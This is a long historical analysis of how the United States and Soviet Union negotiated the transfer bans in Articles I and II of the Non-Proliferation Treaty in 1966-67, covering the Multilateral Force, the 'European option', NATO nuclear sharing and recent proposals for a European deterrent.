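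He suggested a promise not to transfer "nuclear weapons or control over them". Fisher had proposed something similar three days earlier, with good reason. The Atomic Energy Act already prohibited the transfer of American nuclear weapons, and the government had always maintained that its arrangements with allies complied because no transfer took place unless the president decided to use the weapons in a war or in the face of one. A treaty with the same rule would therefore not affect those arrangements. Fisher also noted that American plans no longer included shared ownership of warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had just told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that they saw no current military need for more nuclear sharing with NATO allies.

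On 28 July Fisher gave a simplified text to Alexei Roshchin, who had replaced Tsarapkin. It banned transfer to any non-nuclear state and did not mention groups of states. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet negotiating team, later described the American instructions from archival records in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999). Fisher was to present the text as a personal idea. If Roshchin asked why it left out groups of states, Fisher was to say only that he was looking for simple wording, and then report the reaction. Roshchin called the text a step towards the Soviet view but said it could not be the basis for a treaty unless it dealt with alliances.

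On 30 August Foster told Rusk that a treaty was possible if it banned transfers of nuclear weapons through groups of states as well as direct transfers, and that such a treaty need not affect NATO consultation or the two-key weapons. He wanted President Lyndon Johnson to write to Ludwig Erhard, the West German chancellor, to say that a force with mixed ownership no longer looked feasible. A few days later, according to Timerbaev, the national security adviser Walt Rostow told the president that he and McNamara favoured a deal in which the United States promised never to give up its veto, whatever nuclear organisation the West might create.

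### Rusk and Gromyko in New York

Gromyko had already made one concession when he arrived in New York in September for the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. Timerbaev writes that the Soviet foreign ministry had prepared his instructions on the basis that consultation in McNamara's new NATO committee should not prevent a treaty. By then the ministry was worried about other countries as well as West Germany. Its papers for the party leadership named ten countries that might soon begin to produce nuclear weapons, among them India, Japan, Israel and Sweden.

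Gromyko met Rusk on 22 September. Rusk said that some countries were "seven months pregnant" and that each month of delay made agreement harder. Gromyko asked whether plans for the MLF or its British rival, the Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF), still existed. He would be satisfied if they did not and if the United States would ban both direct and indirect transfer. According to the State Department, Rusk did not answer the question about the plans. He said that the United States could not give Moscow a veto within NATO, but could promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, help others build or fire them, or let any American weapon be fired except on the president's order.

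The Soviet foreign ministry's summary of the talks, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), adds two details that do not appear in the American memorandum. When Gromyko said that Rusk was a better judge of whether the plans still existed, Rusk interjected that he did not know either. Rusk also said, after asking to speak off the record, that NATO and the United States had reasons of their own for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant the first remark, but it fits American policy at the time. Washington had stopped promoting a joint force but had never formally given up the idea.

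Foster and Roshchin spent the next two days on the wording. By the time the ministers met again, over dinner at the Soviet mission on 24 September, they had three versions of the main promise:

- The American version banned transfer to non-nuclear states "directly, or indirectly through military alliances or groups of States".
- The Soviet side wanted to change "through" to "to", so that alliances themselves could not receive nuclear weapons.
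- The third version, which Timerbaev credits to the State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, banned transfer "to any recipient whatsoever" and did not say who the recipients might be.

The dispute about the MLF was over whether the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons only "through" an alliance or also "to" one. A ban on transfers "through" an alliance would stop NATO from passing a bomb on to West Germany but would not stop NATO from owning one. Gromyko complained that the American versions treated alliances as "mere transmitters", and he used three teacups to illustrate his point. In October he drew Rusk a diagram that separated a transfer to a country, a transfer to a country through an alliance, and a transfer to the alliance as such. Rusk did not consider the last a separate case, because he thought an alliance did not exist apart from its members.

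Foster thought the phrase "any recipient whatsoever" answered every concern. He told the Soviet side that a ban on transfer to alliances would be consistent with American law, but that he had a political objection to naming alliances because it would "rub salt in the wound" for the West Germans. Gromyko rejected "any recipient whatsoever", saying that it seemed to forbid a country to transfer weapons to itself and was open to at least two interpretations. The first objection was not strong, but the second was serious, because he had repeatedly told Rusk that he would not sign a text that each capital could read in its own way.

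They made more progress on what to leave out. Rusk said they were discussing peacetime only, and that if war came "all bets were off". He also set aside the decision to go to war, which the United States could not keep to itself in an alliance. According to the State Department, Gromyko called such matters political and preferred to talk about the weapons. He said he was not raising consultation either, because the treaty should state what it prohibited, not what it allowed. When Rusk asked whether the three Polaris submarines the United States had assigned to NATO would violate the treaty, Gromyko said he did not know and that it was too early to discuss existing arrangements.

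The negotiators therefore deliberately left these subjects out of the treaty. This let Rusk tell the allies that the text did not touch NATO's arrangements, and it spared Gromyko from having to approve of them.

### Erhard's visit and the draft that Washington rejected

Erhard and Schröder came to Washington on 26 and 27 September. They told Johnson and his ministers that they were not pressing "at present" for a hardware solution, meaning a share in owning or crewing nuclear forces, but that they needed a voice in a credible deterrent. They also hoped that the talks with Moscow would not deprive them of that voice. Johnson and Erhard welcomed the work of McNamara's committee in their final communiqué, which, unlike earlier ones, did not discuss the MLF. Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the West German defence minister, had told Foster in July that he still wanted hardware, so Erhard's position was a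 concession, though he had only postponed his claim, not withdrawn it.

On 28 September Foster accepted a phrase that the Soviet side had suggested. The new draft banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear state, whether the state received them alone or "collectively with other members" of an alliance or group. Two days later Fisher defended the draft in a memorandum to the White House. He argued that it would not affect the two-key arrangements or NATO planning, and that it would rule out the MLF in its earlier form. He added that no treaty was possible if the United States went back to the wording "national control".

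He lost the argument. Officials who dealt with Germany objected, as did those who wanted to keep a joint force possible, and Johnson discussed the draft with his advisers at Camp David on 1 and 2 October. Rusk recorded afterwards that Johnson saw no prospect that the United States would ever hand over its weapons or the responsibility for firing them, and "no great thrust at present" towards new alliance arrangements. But Johnson would not accept a treaty that required him "to act as if there were no alliance", and he wanted to keep open future arrangements that might be needed "to restrain certain allies". So he still saw a joint force as a possible way to manage West Germany, even though he had no plan to create one.

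Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat, told the Soviet chargé d'affaires more bluntly on 2 October that if Moscow wanted "a public funeral for nuclear-sharing arrangements", the political damage would be too great. The same day, Rusk told Gromyko that the United States would co-sponsor a Soviet resolution asking countries not to hinder a treaty. According to *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Gromyko took this as a sign that the Americans were ready to abandon their plans for a joint force. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, encouraged him the next day by saying that opinion in Washington was divided, that too many cooks were spoiling the broth, and that he himself supported the Soviet interpretation of what the treaty should do.

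### Five assurances to the president

Gromyko met Johnson and Rusk in Washington on 10 October. Rusk offered treaty wording that either left out the recipients or said "any recipient whatsoever". Gromyko again said no, because neither version clearly prevented a transfer to a group of states. He wanted an absolute guarantee, and Rusk's promise that no German soldier would fire a nuclear weapon without American consent was not enough. But he also said that the Soviet Union was troubled by a German share in something like the MLF or ANF, not by allies having a say in nuclear planning.

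Gromyko's advice to Moscow was softer than his position in the talks. Timerbaev reports that on 12 October Gromyko recommended accepting the American wording about "any recipient", because it closed every route and the Americans said it covered groups of states. The Soviet government did not agree until 10 November, so for about a month the two sides were closer than Washington knew.

The Americans meanwhile went back to a more complicated text. Rusk and Fisher drafted a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear state, whether on its own or "by virtue of its membership" in an alliance or group, and not to give up control over them. A memorandum for the president, dated 14 October, assured him on five points. As the U.S. Department of State summarises it, the draft:

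1. would not disturb the existing two-key arrangements with individual allies;
2. would not disturb a NATO committee for planning and consultation;
3. would not affect an allied decision to go to war;
4. would not prevent the United States from assigning Polaris submarines to NATO, or rule out a joint body that included non-nuclear states, provided that this body received no share in owning the warheads and the United States kept control of them;
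5. would let a federated European state inherit the nuclear status of one of its members, though not a looser European defence community.

Rusk and McNamara raised the new paragraph with Johnson on 15 October, and McNamara telephoned him the next evening to ask what he thought. In the Miller Center's transcript, *A Paragraph on Nonproliferation* (1966), McNamara explained that the West Germans could still buy into collective ownership of a missile or an aircraft, but not of the warhead. He said the law would not have let them own a share of the warhead anyway. Johnson asked whether the MLF had assumed that the law would change, and McNamara said it had not, at least on ownership.

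This answer made the concession sound smaller than it was. Kennedy had learned in 1963 that the fleet would require changes to the custody rules, and Fisher's memorandum of July 1966 implies that joint ownership of warheads had once been an option. McNamara may have been making a narrow distinction between custody and ownership. Johnson then asked about the reaction abroad. McNamara expected the Germans to "grumble" and thought there was a reasonable chance that the Russians would accept the text or ask for a fairly small change.

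### From three channels to one phrase

Johnson and Rusk then left for a long tour of the Far East, and Foster could not resume the talks until November. Rusk, still cautious, told Fisher on 9 November that the United States had to be able to renounce the whole operation if necessary.

On 10 November, Foster gave Roshchin the new American text, which no longer contained the phrase "any recipient whatsoever". By Timerbaev's account, Moscow approved that phrase the same day. Roshchin answered on 17 November with a complete draft treaty that contained it but added a ban on transfer "on a group basis" or, as an alternative, together with other members of an alliance.

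Foster would not accept the addition. According to a Soviet note, *Concerning Roshchin's Conversation with Foster on November 17, 1966* (1966), he thought a "group basis" was essentially the same as the "collective basis" Washington had already refused. He said the American text had the same aim but avoided words that pointed too directly at NATO. To reassure Roshchin, he offered orally much of what he would not put in the text, reading out a statement that the treaty would permit no multinational arrangement in which a nuclear power transferred its weapons or gave up control over them.

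Gromyko complained to the American chargé in Moscow that there was a limit to circumspection, and that the American text missed the essence of the problem. But on 25 November Roshchin offered two new versions that did not mention alliances or groups at all:

- In the first, nuclear powers would not transfer weapons "or control over such weapons" to any recipient whatsoever.
- In the second, they would not transfer weapons to any recipient whatsoever and would not "relinquish" control over them to any recipient whatsoever.

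The difference between the two versions was small, but it could have mattered to Bonn. Foster thought the word "relinquish" might better protect a West German veto over the use of American weapons on German soil, presumably because the United States could grant a veto without giving up its own control. Fisher and Meeker recommended the second version to Rusk on 28 November. Before Washington could accept it, Roshchin announced on 5 December that Moscow was ready to consider the first. Foster advised Rusk to accept the first version and to protect the German veto by explaining the American interpretation orally to the Soviet side.

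Timerbaev attributes both final options to the Americans, while the U.S. Department of State says that Roshchin presented them. The American account is probably more reliable on the meeting of 25 November, because it follows a telegram sent that day and Timerbaev was writing more than thirty years later. But the phrase that made agreement possible had come from the American side in September, so both accounts have some truth.

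Because the phrase covered every recipient, it also barred the United States from giving nuclear weapons to Britain. Fisher and Meeker saw no practical loss in this. American law already prohibited the transfer of complete weapons, and the treaty banned help with manufacture only for non-nuclear states, so the United States could continue to cooperate with the British weapons programme.

Rusk showed the text to the foreign ministers of Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Italy at a NATO meeting on 12–14 December, at which the alliance also set up its Nuclear Planning Group. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister in West Germany's new government, had no objection to the text but was not sure he could persuade the cabinet to accept it. Schröder, now the defence minister, wanted to try out the planning group before a decision on the treaty was due. Foster and Roshchin met for the last time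 that year on 14 December. They had tentative agreement on nearly everything except inspections, but neither Washington nor Moscow had yet committed itself.

### The final wording and what each side dropped

The treaty that opened for signature in 1968 kept the December wording of the two articles. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever", "directly, or indirectly". It also promises not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive such weapons or devices, or control over them, from "any transferor whatsoever", not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

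The United States dropped:

- the word "national", which would have confined the ban to weapons under a single country's control;
- its definition of control, which it kept as its own reading but left out of the text;
- the possibility of sharing the ownership of warheads with its allies.

The Soviet Union dropped:

- all mention of alliances and groups of states;
- the word "access", and the wider ban on taking part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons;
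- the clauses about allied troops and the placing of weapons, which would have threatened the two-key arrangements;
- a separate ban on passing on information, which the Americans thought their ban on assistance already covered.

Timerbaev suggests that the Americans moved further from their original position, because they had to overcome their own attachment to the joint force and the resistance of their allies. This seems right about the MLF, but the Soviet side gave up much more on the weapons already in Europe, at least measured against its public draft. Grinevsky and Vorontsov had been saying for months, however, that Moscow did not intend to upset the existing arrangements, so it had probably included some of the demands it dropped in New York in order to trade them away. Timerbaev says that Moscow also accepted American deployments partly because it wanted to be free to place its own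 nuclear weapons on Warsaw Pact territory.

### A joint force without warheads

American officials described the text's effect on the MLF somewhat differently to the Soviets and to Johnson. In New York, Foster assured Roshchin that the treaty would not permit any multinational arrangement that transferred nuclear weapons or control over them. Soviet negotiators concluded that the wording covered every possible case and that the MLF was completely off the agenda. But the fourth assurance to Johnson was that a joint body could still exist if it owned no warheads, and McNamara told him that the West Germans could buy a share in the missiles.

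Both descriptions can be true of the treaty's text. It forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons and of control over them, and on the American reading a missile without its warhead is not a nuclear weapon. NATO members could therefore have jointly owned a fleet of ships and missiles, voted on its use and held vetoes of their own, while the United States owned the warheads and no missile could be fired without its agreement. Such a fleet would have been much closer to a large two-key arrangement than to the "first-class citizenship" that the MLF's supporters had promised Bonn. To Moscow, it would still have looked very much like the fleet that Gromyko had spent three years opposing.

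The Americans knew this. Fisher had written in September that the text then under discussion did not technically rule out a force with jointly owned missiles, but that he expected the Soviet Union to withdraw from the treaty if anyone created one. Meeker doubted that the Russians would ever endorse the American interpretation. He advised against speculating about it, and suggested stating it to them and to Congress at a suitable time. In the autumn of 1966, the agreement depended partly on nobody pressing the point. Vorontsov had said in June that general language with a somewhat different meaning for each side might be the only way to agree. The United States formally gave Moscow its interpretation in April 1967.

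### Did the bargain kill the Multilateral Force?

The MLF has three plausible end dates: December 1964, when Johnson stopped pressing the allies; December 1965, by which time practical work on the fleet had stopped; and autumn 1966, when the United States accepted a treaty text that ruled out the fleet as its planners had conceived it.

Johnson's government probably did not regard the idea of a NATO nuclear force as dead after December 1964. Johnson had left the offer of a fleet open, and his government used up British good will and more than a year of negotiating time in Geneva on treaty language that would protect it. As late as April 1966 he was still asking for proposals that included a NATO nuclear force. Part of the motive for these efforts was to avoid offending Erhard. The argument for dating the fleet's end to December 1964 is that it had never had much support outside Washington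 and Bonn, and could not survive without American pressure.

December 1965 is the best date for the end of the MLF as a practical plan. By then the fleet had no working group and no trial ship, and NATO's defence ministers were occupied with another project. Evidence from the following summer, before Rusk and Gromyko met in New York, supports this date. The Joint Chiefs saw no military need for more sharing, and Fisher assumed that the United States would not share ownership of its warheads.

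Only the option of joint ownership remained, and the bargain ended it, at least in its original form. The prospect of a treaty had also helped to close it off. Rusk believed in October 1966 that Congress would not change the atomic energy law to allow joint ownership if critics could credibly say that it was blocking an agreement with Moscow. Bonn still cared about the option, as Erhard's careful words in September show, and Johnson refused to give it up at Camp David days later.

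In the 1966 bargain, the United States seems to have given up a fleet that it had no intention of building, and in return the Soviet Union stopped contesting the weapons and the planning committee that NATO actually had. The American concession still mattered to Moscow because Soviet leaders could not rule out that a later American president, or a more insistent West German chancellor, would revive the fleet. When Gromyko had asked the American secretary of state whether the plans still existed, the secretary had said that he did not know.

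## The possibility of a future European nuclear force

The treaty wording of December 1966 stopped the United States from giving nuclear warheads to an alliance, but it left open what would happen if several allies merged into one country. The claim that a United States of Europe could inherit British or French nuclear weapons if either country joined it became known as the European option. This claim had caused a serious quarrel between London and Washington in 1965, and in January 1967 it was the treaty question that mattered most to West Germany's leaders.

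### Why Bonn and Rome wanted it, and London and Moscow did not

The idea of a European nuclear force began as a proposed clause in the charter of the Multilateral Force (MLF). West Germany and Italy asked for this "European clause", according to *Draft Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and Britain, 1964-1965* (Kobayashi, 2018). Under the clause, if European integration went far enough, a united Europe would take over its members' nuclear weapons, and the United States would either leave the fleet or give up its veto over firing.

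Such a clause would have made West Germany's and Italy's lower nuclear status temporary. A treaty that ruled out a European force would also have required Britain or France to disarm before merging with its neighbours. Jean Monnet and other supporters of union thought a united Europe was inevitable and, Alberque notes, expected it to take control of the British and French weapons. De Gaulle's France was offering its own version, with the French force at the centre.

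American officials encouraged these hopes without saying exactly what they intended. The official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA, 2025) records a hope in Washington that the fleet might lead to a European union with a nuclear force outside the control of any existing nuclear power. The Soviet government objected that West Germany would dominate such a force. Washington told Moscow, through the Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, that creating one would require merging the existing European nuclear forces. But it would not write that condition into a treaty, because Britain could then have blocked the fleet's development without joining it.

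The British had several reasons to resist. Denis Healey, the defence secretary, feared in October 1964 that the fleet might one day allow the United States to leave NATO, and he did not want to encourage the idea that Europe and America could manage without each other. Britain also had its rank to protect, and *Die dritte Atommacht* (Schrafstetter, 1999) presents British non-proliferation policy as serving that aim as well as the country's policy on Germany. But neither concern seems to have driven the quarrel of 1965, which Kobayashi traces to a Foreign Office department that handled atomic energy and disarmament and had begun work on a treaty before Labour took office.

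### The quarrel over the British draft

In July 1964 the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Valerian Zorin, hinted that Moscow might sign a treaty even if the West kept its plans for the fleet, as long as the plans and the treaty were consistent. The Foreign Office department saw this as an opportunity, because it thought the fleet would look less like proliferation if a treaty limited what it could become. That December the department finished a draft that banned transferring control of nuclear weapons to any state, or to any association in which the nuclear members could not prevent their use.

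Washington had never defined the European option, so the department worked out what it might mean. Kobayashi describes three possibilities:

- **A federation.** Europe unites politically and inherits the nuclear status of a member.
- **A force with a nuclear veto.** Europe remains a group of states. The United States leaves the joint force or drops its veto, but Britain or France can still stop the weapons from being fired.
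- **A force that decides by majority.** Europe remains a group of states, and its members can outvote Britain and France on whether to fire.

The department wanted to ban only the majority-vote force. It reasoned that non-nuclear states would gain control of nuclear weapons if West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands could together order a launch over British and French objections, but not if Britain or France could veto a launch.

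The British showed their draft to the Americans on 23 February 1965, before Washington had its own. Ten days later, the Americans replied that the British draft excluded the European option and would cause difficulties for certain NATO governments. They added that the Soviet Union would reject the draft anyway, since it openly permitted the fleet. Chalfont and Harold Beeley, a senior British diplomat, suggested leaving out the passage about associations for the time being, but the department refused.

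West Germany saw the text in June and complained that it seemed to rule out a European federation that made nuclear decisions by majority vote. The department thought it had allowed for one, and asked whether West Germany seriously believed that handing control to non-nuclear states was compatible with non-proliferation.

On 19 July the Americans proposed the wording they submitted in Geneva that August, and offered to let Britain present it as a British initiative. The wording protected the European option by limiting the total number of states and organisations with independent power to use nuclear weapons. If a European force replaced the French one, Europe would replace France in the count and the total would not rise, whatever voting rules the new force used. The Foreign Office recognised this and declined the offer.

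Kobayashi regards part of the dispute as a misunderstanding. Rusk told colleagues on 22 July that Britain was resisting any treaty that permitted the MLF, but the Foreign Office department objected only to the possibility that the fleet would become a majority-vote force. The next day the British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, wrote to tell him that the real difference was over this "European option". Clearing up the confusion would not have settled the dispute, because the American text allowed such a force and the British text did not. The underlying disagreement was about whom the treaty had to satisfy. Washington wanted a treaty that West Germany could join, while the department wanted one that the Soviet Union and as many other countries as possible would accept.

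Stewart warned Rusk on 7 August that Britain was prepared to submit its draft alone. Rusk replied that nobody would ever sign such a treaty. Four days later Stewart gave way, against the advice of his most senior official on one point. He let the United States submit its draft without a co-sponsor, but insisted on stating Britain's reservations about the first two articles. When Chalfont stated them in Geneva, he added, according to ACDA, that Britain had no intention of merging its nuclear forces with those of its allies.

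Within a year the Americans had largely accepted the British position. In July 1966 Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the disarmament agency, sent Rusk a new draft that would limit the European option essentially to a federation. In his memorandum, which U. Alexis Johnson attached to his own advice, Fisher argued that a federation was the only form of the option still available, since neither Britain nor the United States would hand over control of its weapons. That October, the fifth of the assurances given to President Johnson contained the same limit.

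### The American answer of 1967

Heinrich Knappstein, the West German ambassador in Washington, asked where the treaty text said any of this. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), the record of his meeting on 13 January with William Foster, the agency's director, sets out his problem. Rusk had told the Germans that Moscow regarded a united Europe as something different from the states that formed it. Could the Soviet Union not then call it a "recipient" of British or French weapons? Foster read out a prepared legal reply and gave him a copy. Its argument ran as follows:

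1. What the treaty does not prohibit, it permits. It does not prohibit states from merging or require anyone to destroy nuclear weapons.
2. A new federated state succeeds automatically to the weapons of a nuclear member. Nobody hands them over, so no "transfer" takes place.
3. The non-nuclear members do not receive weapons either, because only the new state acquires them.
4. The new state must control all its external security, including defence and any foreign policy that bears on security. It can leave internal matters to its members.

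President Johnson had set a similar test in 1964, when he asked for full political unity and a central authority able to decide on nuclear use.

Knappstein was impressed but pointed out that Europe would unite gradually, adding members and powers over many years, and asked what it could have in the meantime. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, answered that a defence community could jointly own, pay for and control missiles and aircraft, but could not receive the warheads, which would have to stay under arrangements like those already in NATO. Knappstein then asked about nuclear-armed missiles that could only shoot down other missiles. Foster said the same rule applied, because the treaty did not class any nuclear weapons as purely defensive.

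Rusk had once suggested to Knappstein that the treaty's review and withdrawal clauses might help if Europe integrated in stages. Foster admitted he did not know exactly what Rusk had meant. The clauses offered Bonn very little in practice, since a partly united Europe that wanted warheads would have had to either withdraw from the treaty or persuade the other parties to amend it.

### Does inheritance avoid a transfer?

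The American argument is strongest for a complete merger. A transfer needs someone to give and someone to receive, and after a full merger no separate France would exist to give anything. George Bunn, general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, compared such a merger to Texas joining the Union, when its assets passed automatically to the United States.

It also fits the treaty's purpose as Meeker understood it, which was to limit how many authorities can decide to use nuclear weapons. If France merged with West Germany, the new state would replace France as a nuclear state and the total would stay at five. If Britain joined as well, the total would fall to four.

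One of the weaker claims in the legal reply is that nobody could properly say a new federated state existed unless it inherited the weapons. This is nearly circular, because it makes inheriting the weapons part of the definition of the state whose right to inherit them is in question. A federation could surely exist even if France had given up its nuclear weapons before joining.

Another difficulty is that a new European state would not have met the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states, so it would need to inherit France's legal status as well as its bombs. The nearest precedent is the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991. Other governments accepted Russia as the continuation of the Soviet Union and as a nuclear-weapon state, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the treaty as non-nuclear states. Nuclear status can therefore survive a change of state, but this precedent helps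 only partly, because one country kept the status and the others gave up their claim. In a European federation, the status would extend to the territory and citizens of countries that had renounced nuclear weapons.

Timing matters too. U. Alexis Johnson pointed out that the option would fail if Britain gave up its whole arsenal before merging. It would also fail if France handed its weapons to European institutions while still a separate state, because the transfer would then have both a giver and a recipient.

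Moscow was worried about German influence over nuclear weapons, so counting nuclear states does not answer its objection either. German voters and ministers would have had a large share in the government of a federal Europe. Under the American reading, however, West Germany would have had to give up its own foreign and defence policy to gain that influence. The size of that sacrifice was probably the best practical answer to Soviet fears.

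### What Moscow heard

Soviet officials knew about the American reading well before the treaty opened for signature. Yuli Vorontsov, by then a counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Washington, invited Bunn to lunch on 17 January 1967 after newspapers reported that Bonn wanted a share in a European nuclear force. Bunn (1967), in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Other Arms Control Matters*, records telling Vorontsov that if France merged with Germany, the new state would automatically have nuclear weapons, but an alliance or a group of states would not. Bunn suggested that letting the Americans say this was a small concession in return for a West German signature. Vorontsov neither agreed nor disagreed, and said he did not know what Moscow would think.

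Washington did not try to get a clearer answer. In March 1967 Fisher sent Rusk a draft message to the president that defined the realistic aim as "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction" (*Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). Moscow would never endorse a united Western Europe, because its political objections went far beyond nuclear weapons. But according to the draft, if Moscow publicly claimed that the treaty barred a federal Europe from inheriting nuclear weapons, the treaty would undoubtedly collapse. Rusk had similarly warned that a public contradiction would give the treaty's West German and Italian opponents the pretext they were looking for.

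On 28 April Foster gave his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, a written answer on European unity, along with American answers to other allied questions. Alberque reprints it. The answer kept the test of external security but was more modest than the January reply, which had said that the treaty "must permit" a federated Europe with nuclear weapons. The April text said only that the treaty "does not deal with" European unity and "would not bar" succession. It added that no multilateral body could receive or own weapons.

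Roshchin took the paper without comment, so the Soviet Union did not agree to the European option in any of these exchanges. Its silence shows that it preferred having West Germany in the treaty to arguing publicly about a hypothetical European state, but is weak evidence that Soviet lawyers accepted the reasoning. Washington treated the silence as sufficient. In talking points held by the National Security Archive, it assured allies that the treaty would not prevent a "U.S. of Europe" from succeeding to British or French weapons. West Germany repeated the point when it ratified the treaty.

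France refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and joined only in 1992. Until then Article I did not bind France, so the main legal barrier to a Franco-German nuclear force was West Germany's promise not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them.

### Today's proposals for a European deterrent

French presidents have often said that France's vital interests extend beyond its borders, but have never offered to share the decision to use its nuclear weapons. Jurgensen's *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence* traces this pattern over several decades. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing considered extending the French guarantee to part or all of Western Europe in 1976 and dropped the idea after Gaullist criticism. In 1986 François Mitterrand agreed to consult Bonn, if time allowed, before using French short-range weapons on German soil. France's 1994 defence white paper ruled out a European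 deterrent until Europeans had vital interests that both they and others recognised as European.

Doubts about American protection have since revived the debate. In February 2025, shortly before he became German chancellor, Friedrich Merz called for talks with Britain and France on whether their nuclear protection could extend to Germany. In May, President Emmanuel Macron said in a television interview that he was ready to discuss basing French nuclear-armed aircraft in other European countries. His conditions were that France would not pay for other countries' security and that its president alone would decide on nuclear use. In July, Britain and France declared at Northwood, a British military headquarters, that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated. Macron went further in March 2026, when he offered allies a part in French nuclear exercises and temporary deployments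 of French aircraft, but still no share in the decision on nuclear use.

The American reading of 1967 gives different results for three arrangements that people might propose.

The treaty would allow a federal Europe to hold the French arsenal if the federation ran its members' defence and related foreign policy. The European Union is far from this, because its members keep their own armed forces and make their own decisions about war. Jurgensen mentions a more modest idea, a French deterrent under a common European command with shared funding and doctrine. This would be lawful only if France kept its warheads and the final decision on their use. The final treaty text bans a command that could fire them without French consent, as this would be the kind of majority-vote force that the British tried to ban in 1965.

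**A joint fund for French weapons.** A report commissioned by the German parliament concluded in 2017 that Germany could legally help finance the French deterrent. The treaty's wording supports this. Articles I and II ban helping a non-nuclear state acquire nuclear weapons, but neither mentions a non-nuclear state paying for a nuclear state's weapons. Fisher wrote in 1966 that joint financing remained possible after Washington had given up on shared ownership of warheads. A joint fund would break the treaty if it gave contributors part-ownership of the warheads or the power to order their use.

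**French aircraft in Germany under French control** are the easiest case. If French crews guard the weapons and only the French president can release them, France has moved its weapons without transferring them. This would involve less sharing than NATO's two-key arrangements, in which allied crews fly the aircraft. The 1990 treaty on German reunification bars foreign nuclear weapons from the former East Germany. Germany could ask for a veto over launches from its soil. Meeker told Knappstein in 1967 that such a veto was the opposite of a transfer. Germany could not have the power to order a launch, so it would depend on a French president's judgement in a crisis, much as Adenauer had depended on an American president's.

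## What Articles I and II allow, and the dispute over NATO's arrangements

Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ban the transfer of nuclear weapons and of control over them, but do not mention alliances, foreign bases, training or planning. NATO governments hold that the treaty therefore does not prohibit their nuclear sharing. Their reading comes from explanations that American officials gave to West Germany and other allies in early 1967. The United States passed these explanations to the Soviet Union that April but did not publish them until July 1968, when dozens of countries had already signed the treaty.

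The United States still keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey under two-key arrangements.

### Foster's answers to the West German ambassador

Ambassador Heinrich Knappstein met William Foster in Washington on 13 January 1967, according to a later US State Department history. He went through the wording of Articles I and II before asking about the future of Europe. According to the State Department record, he said that on a superficial reading the text seemed to forbid options of any kind.

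Foster relied on the rule that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. He traced this rule to the 1966 talks with Andrei Gromyko. It is normal in international law, where states are generally free to do what they have not agreed to give up. But it is little use until the parties agree on which acts are prohibited, so Knappstein asked about the treaty's words one by one.

- Leonard Meeker said that "nuclear weapon" had always meant the warhead and never the vehicle that carried it. Knappstein objected that nobody could throw a warhead by itself. Adrian Fisher replied that nobody had ever called an F-104, a fighter-bomber that West Germany flew, a nuclear weapon.
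- Knappstein feared that Moscow would use the ban on "indirect" transfer against NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Foster called "indirectly" a "word of art" that gave the Soviet side psychological reassurance. Meeker gave it a more definite job. He said it stopped a nuclear power from passing weapons through a middleman, and did not widen the meaning of "transfer".
- The planning group could prepare contingency plans, choose targets in advance and discuss strategy, because none of this transferred anything.
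- In a crisis, the president could let crews attach American warheads to allied aircraft and missiles. Foster said that control and safety devices would still prevent anyone from using the weapons without authority.

Knappstein also asked about war. Dean Rusk had told him that the treaty would not apply in a state of war, but the United States was then fighting in Vietnam without a formal state of war. Foster, speaking as a layman, thought the president could dispose of American weapons whether or not a state of war existed. Meeker argued that the treaty dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons, not their use, and pointed out that Washington had refused a Soviet draft containing the word "use". Meeker's argument differs from Rusk's, because a treaty that never covered use would not need to lapse in wartime.

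A month later Foster gave the Japanese ambassador a fuller version of Rusk's argument. He said that if a nuclear power carried out or supported an armed attack that made the use of nuclear weapons imminent, the treaty would be suspended for any country defending itself or an ally against that attack.

### What Washington told Moscow

On 3 February the West German embassy asked for interpretations as binding as the treaty's own obligations, perhaps through an exchange of notes. It argued that a statement in US Senate records would not be enough under international law. It also wanted Washington to notify Moscow officially, so that the Soviet government could not later claim to have understood the treaty differently.

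The paper that Foster handed to Alexei Roshchin on 28 April was less formal than that. Apart from the answer on European unity, it gave three short answers to questions from allies:

1. The treaty prohibits the transfer of bombs and warheads, and of control over them. It does not prohibit the transfer of aircraft, missiles or other delivery systems without warheads.
2. It does not deal with allied consultation and planning on nuclear defence, so long as no transfer of weapons or control results.
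3. It does not deal with the deployment of American nuclear weapons on allied territory, because this involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". From then on the treaty would no longer be controlling.

A February draft of the third answer, written for the West Germans, covered only "existing arrangements". The April version dropped "existing", so it covered new deployments as well as old ones.

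On 11 May Foster read Roshchin a statement on the paper's status. He said the paper was neither a formal instrument nor a secret understanding, and that Washington did not require any Soviet comment. But he added that very serious problems would arise if Moscow officially opposed the interpretations at that late date. Roshchin said he understood.

The Soviet Union stayed silent until late May, when Roshchin told Foster that his government would "not be bound by any unilateral interpretations" and that nobody was entitled to give one. He was responding to the answer on European unity, but his refusal to be bound applied to all the American interpretations. He said he was not formally commenting on whether they were correct. On 2 June Foster replied that he took this to mean only that no country could bind others by its own interpretation, and that negotiations could continue. Roshchin said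 he personally thought it might be better for the two sides to agree on important interpretations in advance.

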